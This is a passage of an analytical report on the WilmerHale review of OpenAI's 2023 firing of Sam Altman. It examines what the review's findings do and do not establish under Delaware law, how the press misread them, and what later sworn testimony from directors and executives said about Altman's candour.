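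Where the two agree, they are only partly independent confirmation of each other, because both rely heavily on the directors' explanations of their own motives. The summary is still the better evidence, because the lawyers could compare those explanations with documents from before the firing, when the directors had no public reputation to defend.

### How the directors carried out the firing

The findings most critical of the prior Board concern how it fired Altman. WilmerHale found that the directors acted on "an abridged timeframe", gave no advance notice to "key stakeholders", and did not conduct a full inquiry or give Altman a chance to address their concerns.

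The committee did not name the stakeholders, but reporting at the time suggests who they were. MacLellan cited several reports that Brockman, the board's chair, was not on the video call when the directors dismissed Altman. She also listed major investors besides Microsoft, including Thrive, Khosla Ventures and Sequoia Capital, and quoted Evan Epstein, a corporate governance specialist at UC Law San Francisco, who said all the investors had been surprised. Lightcap's message shows that senior managers were also surprised. The last-minute warnings that Murati and Microsoft received hardly count as notice for a decision of this size.

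It is less clear whether the directors owed anyone more notice. MacLellan wrote that they had no obligation to consult the major investors, though failing to win them over did not help the company. Epstein was most astonished that the chair did not know. Jo-Ellen Pozner, who teaches management at Santa Clara University, thought the directors might have made the right decision but undermined it by carrying it out poorly.

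The findings are compatible with Pozner's view. They describe a rushed process, but the committee did not report that the haste broke any law or OpenAI's own rules. It also did not give the directors' reasons for moving so quickly, though WilmerHale presumably asked about them.

### Discretion to dismiss Altman, but no obligation

The last finding is that the prior Board "acted within its broad discretion to terminate Mr. Altman", but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". This means the directors could lawfully fire Altman but did not have to.

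Several journalists treated the summary as a verdict against the firing and attributed conclusions to it that it does not contain. Deliso (2024), in *Sam Altman to remain as CEO of OpenAI, rejoin board*, reported for ABC News that WilmerHale had found the removal "wasn't warranted". Gerut wrote that the summary absolved the directors for firing Altman while also finding that they should not have fired him. Semafor went further and described an investigation into Altman's conduct that had "found no wrongdoing".

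The Associated Press stayed closer to the summary's wording than ABC did. Its story, which also ran as Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024), reported that the prior Board had acted within its discretion and quoted the words about removal instead of paraphrasing them. A reader of the ABC story would have thought that the lawyers had called the firing a mistake, but the committee reported no opinion from them on whether it was a good decision.

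### The committee's recommendation and the board's confidence

The summary says that Special Committee members Taylor and Summers reviewed WilmerHale's seven findings and recommended that the full board endorse the November 21 decision to rehire Altman and Brockman. They also expressed their "full confidence" in the two men's continued leadership.

The full board made the same declaration in the announcement OpenAI published with the summary. It expressed "full confidence" in Altman and Brockman, citing the record WilmerHale had developed and the committee's recommendation. Taylor was also referring to the directors when he called the conclusion unanimous.

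Two groups of directors therefore declared their confidence in Altman, and neither presented it as a finding of the law firm. This is normal in an internal investigation, where the lawyers report findings and the directors decide what to do. If trust had broken down, and the directors could lawfully dismiss Altman but had no duty to, a board could have kept him or looked for someone else. Taylor and Summers also had to weigh other things, such as his performance since November and the risk of another staff revolt, and they did not say how they had weighed them.

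News reports tended not to separate the investigation's findings from the board's confidence in Altman. The Los Angeles Times version opened by saying that OpenAI had full confidence in Altman "after the conclusion of an outside investigation". That is accurate, but a hurried reader could easily mistake the confidence for the investigation's result. Deliso overstated the final finding in paraphrase but more clearly attributed the confidence to the board.

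The recommendation had little immediate effect on Altman's job, because he had been back in it for more than three months. It mattered because the board now formally endorsed an arrangement the directors had reached under extreme pressure. OpenAI's announcement includes the declaration of confidence that followed the committee's recommendation, but doesn't mention a separate vote on the endorsement.

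OpenAI also returned Altman to the board that day and elected Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo as directors. OpenAI (2024) called their election "a first step" towards a larger board. The company also announced new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, the staff hotline and additional board committees.

### Taylor's call with reporters

On a video call with reporters that day, Taylor gave an account of the findings that largely matched the summary. He repeated most of its list of concerns that had not driven the firing. His two main additions were that the prior Board "acted in good faith" and that the breakdown in trust extended to Brockman.

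Directors act in good faith when they honestly believe they are serving the organisation. The written summary's closest equivalent to "good faith" is its finding that the directors believed the firing would ease management problems. Taylor mentioned that belief right after saying "good faith", which suggests he was paraphrasing the finding.

Taylor was inconsistent about Brockman even during the call, since OODA Loop also quotes him calling the matter "simply a breakdown in trust between the board and Mr. Altman". He may have named both men in the other version by mistake, or because of findings about Brockman that the committee did not publish.

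The summary and Taylor's remarks on a call also differ, though less, on the management problems. According to the summary, the prior Board believed that its actions would mitigate "internal management challenges", which suggests the challenges existed. Taylor spoke of "some of the challenges that it perceived", which leaves open whether they existed. People choose their words less carefully on a call than in a published text, so the summary is the safer guide to what the committee meant to report.

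Altman also told reporters he was pleased that "this whole thing is over" and complained that "people with an agenda" had leaked information to harm the company. He apologised for a dispute with a former director, which he said he could have handled "with more grace and care". He did not name the director, but Semafor pointed out that he had fallen out with Toner. In the reported remarks, he did not concede that he had misled the board.

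### The missing findings on Brockman

The published mandate covered Brockman's removal from the board as well as Altman's, but none of the seven findings mentions Brockman. They describe a breakdown in trust with Altman, the board's discretion to dismiss him, and conduct by him that did not mandate removal. WilmerHale concluded that the November 17 post accurately described the directors' reasons, but the post gave no reason for removing Brockman as chair, so this conclusion does not explain that decision.

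The committee nevertheless recommended endorsing Brockman's rehiring and declared full confidence in him. Unlike Altman, Brockman had resigned, so rehiring him reversed his own decision. But the prior Board had also removed him as a director, and he did not regain his seat in March. Gerut reported that both men would rejoin the board, but OpenAI's announcement named only Altman and gave no reason for leaving Brockman out.

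## What the wording does and does not establish

Readers of the summary disagreed most about its last finding, that the prior Board "acted within its broad discretion to terminate Mr. Altman" but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The finding means that the directors were free to fire him but did not have to. It does not establish that they should not have fired him, as some readers concluded, or that he had done nothing wrong, as others did.

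### What directors may do and what they must do

According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that the board acted within its broad discretion when it fired Altman, but that his conduct did not mandate removal. Firing him and keeping him were therefore both within the board's discretion. These findings alone do not establish whether Altman had behaved well or whether the board treated him fairly.

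WilmerHale's finding has the same structure, since it left the directors free to fire Altman or to keep him. The sentence does not establish that they were wrong to fire him, because it contains no judgment that keeping him was the better choice. It also contains no finding about what he did, so a reader cannot conclude from it that he did nothing wrong.

The wording also gives little support to Altman's critics. A board can lawfully replace a chief executive who has committed no misconduct, so the lawfulness of Altman's firing is not evidence that he misled anyone.

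Suppose three small charities each have a manager whom the directors no longer trust:

- **The misread manager** is honest but careless with words. He tells the directors that a contract is "done", meaning that the two sides have agreed on terms, and they think he means signed. After several such misunderstandings they decide he is a liar. They are mistaken, but they may still dismiss him if they honestly believe the charity needs someone else.
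- **The misleading manager** repeatedly plays down delays and leaves out bad news. One reasonable board might dismiss him. Another might value his work enough to warn him and start checking what he says.
- **The embezzling manager** is taking the charity's money, and the directors know that he will continue for as long as he has the job. If they keep him anyway, they betray the organisation they are supposed to protect.

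| Manager | Has trust broken down? | May the directors dismiss him? | Must they dismiss him? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread | Yes | Yes | No |
| Misleading | Yes | Yes | No |
| Embezzling | Yes | Yes | Yes |

WilmerHale's finding rules out only a case like the embezzler's. It would be equally true whether Altman resembled the manager who was misread or the one who misled people. The public argument about the firing was largely about which of those two he was.

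The sentence was still useful to the board. Its first half protects the directors who fired Altman from the charge that they exceeded their powers, and its second half protects those who kept him, because endorsing his return would have been a breach of duty if his conduct had obliged a board to dismiss him. "Did not mandate removal" is roughly what a lawyer would tell a client who asked whether it was allowed to keep him, and Taylor and Summers needed an answer to that question before they could recommend the endorsement.

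### What could "mandate" a removal

The summary doesn't name the rule or standard that WilmerHale had in mind. The word "removal" in the last finding is also slightly ambiguous. It probably refers to Altman's firing as chief executive, because the sentence contrasts it with the discretion "to terminate", and the committee probably chose a different word to avoid repetition. But where OpenAI describes the mandate, it uses "removal" for Altman's loss of his board seat and "termination" for his loss of the chief executive's job. A very literal reader could therefore take the finding to mean that his conduct didn't require the board to take away his seat.

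A statute, the organisation's bylaws, a contract or the directors' fiduciary duties of care and loyalty could require a board to dismiss its chief executive.

Delaware's corporate statute contains no such obligation. The Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* places a corporation's business under the direction of its board. Unless the charter provides otherwise, the same rule covers nonstock corporations, including nonprofits like OpenAI's. Under the next section, officers such as a chief executive serve for terms set by the bylaws or the board, until a successor takes over or until their earlier "resignation or removal". That section lists no misconduct that compels removal, and it does not require the board to have a reason for removing an officer.

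Other laws can force an executive out. For example, a court can bar someone who has committed securities fraud from serving as an officer of a public company. OpenAI was private, and there is no sign that Altman faced such an order.

An organisation's bylaws could require the board to dismiss an executive in certain circumstances, but this would be unusual because directors rarely want to limit their own discretion. Executives' contracts often define "cause" for dismissal, but these clauses usually determine what the company owes an executive who is dismissed. They allow the board to dismiss an executive on certain terms but do not oblige it to do so. The committee cited no bylaw or contract.

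That leaves fiduciary duty as the only likely legal source of an obligation to dismiss Altman, though WilmerHale might have meant something less formal, such as what any responsible board would do. If almost nothing can legally oblige a board to dismiss its chief executive, the finding that Altman's conduct did not do so is very weak evidence in his favour. It would be considerably stronger evidence if the standard was ordinary good practice.

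### How high the bar is under Delaware law

Delaware courts review most board decisions under the business judgment rule. They presume that directors acted in good faith, with adequate information and in the honest belief that they were helping the corporation. Unless a plaintiff rebuts that presumption, the court does not consider whether the decision was wise.

Directors also have a duty of oversight, called the Caremark duty after a 1996 case. The National Law Review's *The Ramifications of The Delaware Court of Chancery’s McDonald’s Decision* (2023) describes it as a duty to set up effective reporting systems or controls and to monitor them. A board can breach it by knowingly ignoring a serious warning, or "red flag." If any legal duty could have forced OpenAI's directors to act against Altman, this is the most obvious candidate.

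A lawsuit by McDonald's shareholders shows how much discretion the duty leaves directors. In December 2018, directors on the company's audit committee learned that David Fairhurst, the head of human resources, had pulled an employee onto his lap at a staff party in front of more than 30 colleagues. They also heard about an incident in 2016 and an earlier warning about his drinking. The company ostensibly had a zero-tolerance policy on sexual harassment, and Fairhurst was the executive responsible for a respectful workplace. The committee let him stay, but he gave up half of his target bonus for the year and signed a "Last Chance" letter.

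The shareholders argued that the directors had acted improperly by not firing Fairhurst then. The court dismissed that claim and all the others against the directors, according to the law firm Goodwin (2023). Laster (2023), in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, called Fairhurst's record "the most vibrant of red flags" but held that the business judgment rule protected the decision to give him another chance. The shareholders needed facts suggesting bad faith, and even a grossly negligent response would not have been enough. The directors had responded to the wider problem during 2019 with outside consultants, new policies and training. The shareholders lost even though the judge, ruling before any trial, had to assume that their factual allegations were true.

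The ruling bears on the phrase "did not mandate removal" because it shows that directors can have a duty to respond to misconduct without having a duty to dismiss the person responsible. A board that caught its chief executive misleading it could warn him, require written reports, or give directors their own access to his staff. Directors who responded in one of these ways in good faith would probably satisfy Delaware law, even with proof that he had misled them several times. Under this standard, only something close to the embezzler's case would mandate removal.

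The McDonald's case differs from OpenAI's in ways that limit the comparison. Fairhurst ran one department, and directors could learn about his behaviour from witnesses. A chief executive who misleads the board makes it harder for directors to find out anything else, so remedies short of dismissal are less dependable. McDonald's is also a business with shareholders, whereas OpenAI's directors owed their duty to a charitable mission. Finally, Laster was deciding whether directors might be personally liable. A lawyer can reasonably advise a board to dismiss someone even if no court would hold the directors liable for refusing. WilmerHale may therefore have applied a lower standard than the court did, but the summary doesn't show how much lower.

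The same lawsuit helps explain the other half of the finding, that the prior Board had discretion to act as it did. In November 2019 the McDonald's directors dismissed the chief executive, Stephen Easterbrook, without cause after learning of an improper relationship with an employee. The shareholders complained that this was too lenient and too hasty, and that a full investigation would have exposed three more relationships. Laster answered that the business judgment rule protects directors from liability for a good-faith decision, even one that is objectively wrong. Easterbrook later agreed to return $105 million in cash and equity, according to Goodwin.

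OpenAI's directors also acted quickly and without a full inquiry, but they were criticized for the opposite reason, being too harsh. Their haste could be a serious management failure and still fall within their discretion. The word "broad" in "broad discretion" describes the freedom that Delaware law gives boards in general, so it isn't praise for these directors.

Taylor may have been stating something that the written finding implies when he told reporters that the prior Board "acted in good faith." The business judgment rule doesn't protect directors who act in bad faith, so a lawyer who found that the directors had acted within their discretion would normally have concluded that they acted in good faith.

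The Easterbrook episode also shows why it matters which conduct the finding covers. The McDonald's directors may have known about only a fraction of their chief executive's conduct when they dismissed him. The OpenAI committee did not say whether "his conduct" meant what the company's four directors knew in November 2023 or everything WilmerHale had found by March 2024. The second meaning is more natural, and Taylor and Summers would have needed it for their own decision. If the lawyers meant the first, the finding would not cover anything they discovered later.

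David Schizer, Musk's paid expert on nonprofit governance, applied a stricter standard when he testified about customary practice at the 2026 trial. Musk's lawyer asked him to assume, among other things, that Altman had released a model without a safety review and had falsely said it did not need one. Schizer answered that a board "cannot accept that conduct", in the words of The Mendocino Voice (2026), even if the model turned out to be safe. He also called it unacceptable for a chief executive not to give the board complete and reliable information.

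Even this does not establish a duty to dismiss. Directors can refuse to accept conduct by reprimanding the person, changing the rules or reducing his authority. Schizer's general testimony about dismissal likewise concerned what a board may do. His opinion also rested on facts that Musk's side still had to prove.

### What "breakdown in trust" leaves out

In its November post, OpenAI blamed Altman. The summary instead describes a loss of trust "between the prior Board and Mr. Altman". The word "between" makes the breakdown sound mutual, and the committee did not say whether the directors had good reason for their distrust.

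To judge whether Altman misled the directors, a reader would need to know what he told them, what the truth was, and whether he knew it at the time. Trust between a charity's board and its manager can break down whether the manager misled the board or was misread by it. In either case, an observer could confirm the breakdown in trust without examining any of the disputed statements.

The phrase supports the prior Board in one respect. Part-time directors learn most of what they know about an organisation from its managers. If they cannot rely on the chief executive, they cannot do their job, even if the misunderstanding is partly their own fault. McCauley made a similar point about OpenAI in a recorded deposition that the jury watched in 2026. According to The Mendocino Voice, she believed that the nonprofit structure could resist investor pressure but depended on the leadership keeping the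 board informed. A loss of trust can therefore be a sound reason to replace the chief executive without proving that he lied.

A breakdown in trust can be repaired, and the directors might have tried to do so by putting their concerns to Altman. WilmerHale found that they did not give him an opportunity to address them. The committee did not say whether a conversation would have restored their trust or only given him time to organise against them.

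### Reasons, motives and facts

WilmerHale's finding that the November post "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales" does not support the accusation in the post, because an account of someone's reasons can be accurate even when the reasons are bad. A newspaper can correctly report that a jury convicted a man because it believed an eyewitness, even if the eyewitness had picked out the wrong man.

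The finding counts against the suspicion that the directors used the charge about candour to hide another motive, and so supports their honesty. However, the test was not very demanding, because the post was vague and contained few details that the lawyers could have found inaccurate.

The finding about safety is also about motive. The committee reported that the board's decision to fire Altman "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". This wording does not establish whether OpenAI's products were safe, or whether WilmerHale examined their safety.

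The summary says only that concerns about OpenAI's product safety, finances or statements to investors did not cause the firing. The Washington Post nonetheless reported that the firm had not found any problems in these areas. This difference mattered in practice because the Post also reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating whether OpenAI had misled its investors. A finding that it had not misled them would have been valuable to the company, but the committee did not publish one.

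In their 2024 letter to The Economist, Taylor and Summers read too much into the same sentence. They wrote that the review had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern "necessitated" Altman's replacement, and as support they quoted the sentence about what the decision "did not arise out of". That sentence is about what motivated the directors. It doesn't show whether a safety concern should have forced them to act, because a board can overlook a danger that ought to have alarmed it. The two men had heard WilmerHale's full findings, so they may have known of a conclusion that justified their stronger claim. The finding that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal would give that claim some support, if the lawyers considered his conduct on safety when they made it.

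Safety is also harder to separate from candour than the summary implies. A director may have no view on whether a product is dangerous and still object to a false statement about how the company tested it. Schizer's answer about the unreviewed model relied on that distinction, since he thought the conduct unacceptable even if the model was safe. WilmerHale could have classed such a complaint as a matter of trust, and the statement that safety concerns did not drive the decision would remain true. The summary does not show how the lawyers classed such complaints.

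### Whether the review "cleared" Altman

Many news reports said or implied that the review had cleared Altman. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) did so in its headline, but its first sentence said that the review had cleared him of any wrongdoing "that would have mandated being fired". That qualification makes the claim much weaker, and readers who saw only the headline missed it.

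The Information went further in a newsletter by Martin Peers, which said OpenAI had announced that the investigation ended in Altman's "complete exoneration". OpenAI's announcement contains no such statement. Peers was mocking the review and suggested that the lawyers could have saved time by talking to the reporters who had covered the story. The phrase may therefore have been partly sarcastic, but it still presented the official result as a full acquittal.

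In *OpenAI Details WilmerHale Report As Altman Rejoins Board*, Nilsson (2024) of the legal news service Law360 accurately paraphrased WilmerHale's finding as saying that Altman's conduct "didn't require his removal". ABC's version, that the removal "wasn't warranted", is inaccurate because conduct can warrant a dismissal without requiring one. WilmerHale's published findings don't settle whether Altman's conduct justified his dismissal, because directors can act within their discretion whether or not they have a good case against the person they dismiss.

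The word "cleared" is defensible because, in everyday speech, an inquiry clears someone if it ends without a finding against him and he keeps his job. WilmerHale worked for three months and interviewed the people who had accused Altman, and the committee published no finding that he had lied. Taylor and Summers declared their confidence in him "with knowledge of the review's findings". Endorsing his return would have exposed them to serious legal risk if the lawyers had reported theft or something as grave, so the summary is evidence against misconduct of that kind.

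The defence fails on the board's charge that Altman had not been candid with the directors. WilmerHale did not say in any published finding whether he had been. The committee had strong reason to publish a favourable answer if it had one, because the accusation was public and damaging, and a statement that the lawyers had found no evidence of deception would have explained the committee's confidence better than anything else in the text.

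The missing sentence makes it less likely that "complete exoneration" fairly describes what WilmerHale told its client, but it does not prove guilt. Lawyers are reluctant to certify that someone has been honest, especially when the dispute concerns private conversations with no record. The committee may also have wanted to avoid saying publicly that the departed directors were wrong.

### Whether lying to the board would have required removal

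Supporters of Altman have a better argument than the headlines, which a commenter on an internet forum offered as a guess. The argument is that lying to a board would surely mandate removal, and WilmerHale found that Altman's conduct did not, so the lawyers presumably found no evidence that he had lied to the board.

The conclusion follows if the opening premise is true. The premise has some appeal as a rule of good management. Many directors would say they could not work with a chief executive who had lied to them, and Schizer's testimony supports that view.

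The premise is probably false under Delaware law. The McDonald's directors could keep an executive who had violated a zero-tolerance policy, and nothing in that ruling suggests that dishonesty leaves a board with no choice. WilmerHale's lawyers were advising a client with legal duties, so they more likely used "mandate" in a legal sense than in the commenter's everyday one. If so, they could have found several lies and still written the same sentence.

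The argument also depends on treating all untruths alike. The board accused Altman of being "not consistently candid", which covers half-truths and omissions as well as outright lies. Someone may believe that a deliberate lie about a major matter must end in dismissal without believing the same about an evasive answer. Even if WilmerHale found that Altman had not lied, that would not settle whether he misled the board in these lesser ways.

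Many of Altman's opponents accept the premise too. Another forum writer argued that a chief executive who lies to a board to take control of it must go, and was fairly sure that Altman had done this. To someone who believes that, the finding looks like evidence that the review failed. Supporters and opponents agree on the rule but disagree about the facts, and each side interprets the finding's wording according to what it already believes about Altman, so the finding cannot settle their dispute.

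A weaker form of the supporters' argument still holds. The more serious and better documented the deception, the harder it would have been for Taylor and Summers, two prominent directors, to declare their full confidence in Altman after learning of it. The summary is therefore some evidence that WilmerHale did not find proof of grave, deliberate lies, but it is not strong evidence, because the two directors also had to consider the risk of another staff revolt.

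### Whether the committee left the question open on purpose

Critics of the review think its gaps are deliberate. They believe the committee wanted to end the dispute without ruling on it, so it told the old directors that they had acted lawfully and told Altman that he could stay, without saying who had been honest. The forum post *An OA update* takes this view.

The text fits that account well. Lawyers and directors choose their words carefully, and the committee had good reasons to avoid a verdict. Finding that Altman had misled the board would have made it hard to defend keeping him, while finding that he hadn't could have provoked a detailed public answer from Toner and McCauley. Any specific statement might also have become an exhibit in Musk's lawsuit.

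Readers cannot tell from the text whether the committee was hiding a clearer conclusion. WilmerHale may have told Taylor and Summers that the evidence on candour was mixed, in which case the vague wording would be an honest report of an uncertain result. The firm may also have seen its task as advising on what the two boards could lawfully do, and so never have tried to decide whether Altman was truthful. Either possibility would lead to much the same summary as deliberate evasion. The critics are right that the committee left the main question open, but their claim about its intentions goes beyond the evidence.

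Readers can easily overlook an open question when a well-known law firm's name is attached to it. According to PYMNTS, Musk's lawyers argued in court before the 2026 trial that jurors might rely on the firm's reputation instead of weighing the facts themselves, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California later barred OpenAI from using the scope or nature of the review to bolster its position. Readers of the summary ran the same risk in March 2024. They knew that a prominent firm had investigated and that Altman was staying, and many of them inferred a verdict that the summary did not give.

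## What directors and executives later said about Altman's conduct, 2024 to 2026

The committee left open whether Altman had misled the directors, but several people at the centre of the firing later addressed the question. Toner and McCauley gave their answers in the press in May 2024. They, Sutskever, Murati and Altman all later gave sworn evidence in Musk's lawsuit. All five had something at stake. Toner and McCauley were defending their own decision, Sutskever and Murati had founded their own AI companies, and Altman was a defendant.

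### The exchange of May 2024

Toner and McCauley published an article in The Economist on May 26, 2024, less than three months after the review ended. The article was mainly about regulation. According to Business Insider, they argued that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves, and they stood by the decision to remove Altman. Their reason, as quoted in Editor & Publisher, was "long-standing patterns of behavior" that had "undermined the board’s oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols". They also wrote of a "toxic culture of lying", as quoted by The Decoder, an AI news site.

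Toner gave examples two days later on a podcast, The TED AI Show, in what she called her first long interview since the investigation closed. Fortune (2024) quoted her as saying that Altman had for years withheld information, misrepresented what was happening at the company and was "in some cases outright lying to the board". She described four episodes:

- Nobody told the directors in advance about the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. They learned of it on Twitter.
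- Altman did not tell them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, an investment fund bearing the company's name, while he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI.
- On several occasions he gave them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not judge how well those processes worked.
- After she published a research paper in October 2023, he lied to other directors to try to push her off the board.

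Toner conceded that Altman could always offer an innocent explanation for any one case, but she argued that the cases added up until all four directors who fired him had stopped believing what he told them. A board can reasonably lose confidence in someone this way. But the directors' judgment is hard to check from outside, because a run of honest mistakes could look much the same to directors who were already suspicious.

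Taylor and Summers replied in a letter in The Economist on Thursday, May 30. Business Insider's *OpenAI board members brush off warning from ex-directors and defend Sam Altman* (2024) covered the letter as part of a week of "dueling op-eds". Taylor and Summers wrote that they did not accept the two women's claims about events at OpenAI. They answered only one of Toner's four examples in any detail, the one about ChatGPT. They wrote that OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project and built it on GPT-3.5, a model that had already been available for more than eight months.

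Taylor and Summers have a fair point that the release seemed minor at the time, since few people foresaw how popular ChatGPT would become. But they did not deny that the directors had heard nothing about it beforehand. The omission matters more if managers regularly told the board about smaller projects.

Taylor and Summers also wrote that in six months of nearly daily contact they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". Those six months came after the previous board had dismissed him for lack of candour and he had returned as chief executive. He had strong reason to be careful with the new board, so their experience is weak evidence of what he told their predecessors.

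Otherwise, they relied on the review. They regretted that Toner kept returning to issues that the WilmerHale inquiry had "thoroughly examined". If that is right, the lawyers looked into her examples, or at least the subjects they concerned. Readers could not have learned this from the summary. But the letter did not include the lawyers' conclusions about the startup fund, the safety processes or the attempt to remove Toner. It quoted a finding about the directors' motives, which did not address her complaint that Altman had misinformed the board about safety procedures.

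### Sutskever's memo and its sources

In March 2025 Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal published a long reconstruction of the firing. *OpenAI #12*, a post by the blogger thezvi, summarised its main facts, including that Sutskever had collected dozens of examples of alleged lies and other bad conduct by Altman. Hagey also reported an allegation that Altman had said a safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, when Toner found that it had approved only one. That allegation is specific enough to check against company records.

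Thezvi concluded from Hagey's article that the directors had a fiduciary duty to fire Altman, were lying about what had happened, or both. Under the Delaware decisions, the facts in the article would not establish a duty to fire him even if they were all correct. The argument also leaves out the possibility that the directors honestly repeated unchecked accusations. Sutskever's deposition on October 1, 2025, made that possibility much harder to ignore.

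Steven Molo, Musk's lawyer, took Sutskever through the 52-page memo, which opens with the charge of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever confirmed that he had held this view, had told the independent directors so before writing the memo, and had wanted them to fire Altman. He did not send Altman the memo because he expected that Altman, once aware of the discussions, "would just find a way to make them disappear".

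Sutskever thought the request for the memo most likely came from D'Angelo, who had asked him whether he had screenshots. By then Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and had been waiting until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". So the directors' main written evidence came from a man who had already made up his mind, and the people who requested it knew what he thought. He said he had been "pretty careful" in writing the memo, but it presented only the case against Altman.

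The clearest example of the memo's reliance on Murati's unchecked accounts is its allegation that Y Combinator, a company that invests in start-ups, had pushed Altman out as president for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, and Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, is friendly to Altman but was there at the time. He has publicly disputed the allegation, saying the firm wanted Altman to stay but asked him to choose between running it and running OpenAI.

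Sutskever also testified from his own experience that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". According to Hagey, Altman had promised each man that he could set the direction of research, and the company lost months of work as a result. Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, asked Sutskever whether he had perceived this as lying. Sutskever's lawyer objected and cut off the questions on the subject, so Sutskever never answered.

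Sutskever did not retract the memo. When Eddy asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view of one of its central allegations, Sutskever said no, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". Testifying in person at the trial in May 2026, he said he had spent months gathering evidence of what he described as a pattern of deception and poor management by Altman, the television station KEYT reported.

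A month before that appearance, The New Yorker had described memos by several OpenAI staff members, calling them "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), the writers included Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI executive who left to co-found its competitor Anthropic. Amodei's complaints are useful because, unlike Sutskever's, they did not depend on Murati's screenshots, though he too now competes with Altman.

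### What the jury heard in May 2026

The jury watched recordings of 2025 depositions by Murati, Toner and McCauley, who did not appear in person. According to Sources, a technology news site, the court had unsealed parts of the depositions in the months before the trial.

Murati's testimony was the most important because she had been the source of so much in the memo. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), a Reuters story, quoted her as saying that Altman was "creating chaos" and had at times deceived her and others. She was concerned about him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". When a lawyer asked whether by the fall of 2023 she perceived Altman as candid with her, she answered "not always" after a very long pause, according to a courtroom reporter's notes that Futurism (2026) reproduced.

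Murati also testified directly about an episode that Sutskever had known of only through her. OpenAI's internal deployment safety board reviews models before release. Murati said Altman told her the legal department had decided that GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of the company's main model, did not need to go through that board. She then asked Jason Kwon, the general counsel. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026) quoted her conclusion that what Kwon was saying and what Altman was saying were "not the same thing".

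Murati's evidence is much better than the memo. She heard both men and checked the claim when it mattered, which nobody on the board had done. But it does not prove that Altman lied, because she did not hear what Kwon had told him. Altman might have misunderstood a lawyer's qualified answer, or made it sound clearer than it was. Sutskever did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board, or whether Altman had wanted it to. Murati's evidence supports one of the facts that Molo had asked Schizer to assume, the false statement about the review, but she was describing what Altman told her, not what he told the directors.

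Murati nevertheless wanted Altman to remain chief executive. She thought he had not always been truthful with her, but that losing him in this way was worse. During the crisis she feared that the company would fall apart, and she pressed the directors for a fuller justification of the firing.

Toner repeated under oath that the board had learned about ChatGPT through social media. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, quoted her as saying she was used to the board not being informed about things. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time of the release, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that the company was releasing ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so her evidence would carry little weight alone. But it agrees with Toner's, and OpenAI's directors had not disputed the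 basic fact in 2024.

McCauley testified that the board had "buckets of concerns" about Altman's leadership, including lies and resistance to oversight, and that his behaviour had caused "repeated crisis events", according to The Mendocino Voice. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) took its headline from her accusation of a culture of lying. Her knowledge of that culture seems to have been largely second-hand, since she said the board was hearing about it and about other people who had begun to copy Altman's dishonesty. She also had her own doubts about whether she could trust what he told the board.

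In Hagey's account, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board because of her paper, but McCauley had said no such thing. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, a news article on the trial, reported that McCauley told the court Altman had misrepresented her intentions to another director. People familiar with the directors' discussions had earlier told The Wall Street Journal, more mildly, that Altman "left a misleading perception" of another member's view. When Eddy asked Sutskever about his conversation with Altman on whether to ask Toner to leave, Sutskever could not remember the specifics. But he said he had considered her paper close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish and had, at least at one point, supported her departure.

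The main allegations therefore differ a good deal in how directly the witnesses knew about them.

| Allegation | What a witness knew directly | What depended on someone else |
|---|---|---|
| The board had no notice of ChatGPT | Toner and Zilis were directors at the time | Nothing essential |
| Altman misreported legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo | Murati heard his version and Kwon's | What Kwon had told Altman |
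| Altman misreported McCauley's view of Toner | McCauley knew what she had said | What Altman told Sutskever |
| Altman made conflicting promises about research | Sutskever knew what Altman told him | What Altman told Pachocki |
| Y Combinator pushed Altman out | Neither Sutskever nor Murati was involved | The whole account |

Altman testified on May 12 that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but that he was "not trying to deceive the board", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman testifies in landmark OpenAI trial* (2026). He was denying intent. The directors could still have received inaccurate or incomplete information from him, and by referring to "misunderstandings" he almost conceded that they had. Elsewhere in his testimony he went further and denied having misled anyone in the company.

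Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* described how Musk's lawyers used the evidence of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility. Altman answered that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Asked about people calling him a liar, he replied "I have heard people say that", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. When Molo asked whether he knew that McCauley had accused him of creating a toxic culture of lying, he said he did "not hear" her testimony, Futurism reported. He also said he was not aware of some of the specific accusations, according to KEYT. In none of these answers did Altman give an alternative account of a particular episode, which a reader would need to decide whether to believe him or Murati.

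### Haste, the missing inquiry and the loss of trust

Later testimony supports WilmerHale's criticism of how the directors acted better than any other part of the summary. Sutskever, who voted for the firing, said the process "was rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters". A witness who criticises his own side is usually more believable than one who defends it, but Sutskever had long regretted his vote by then.

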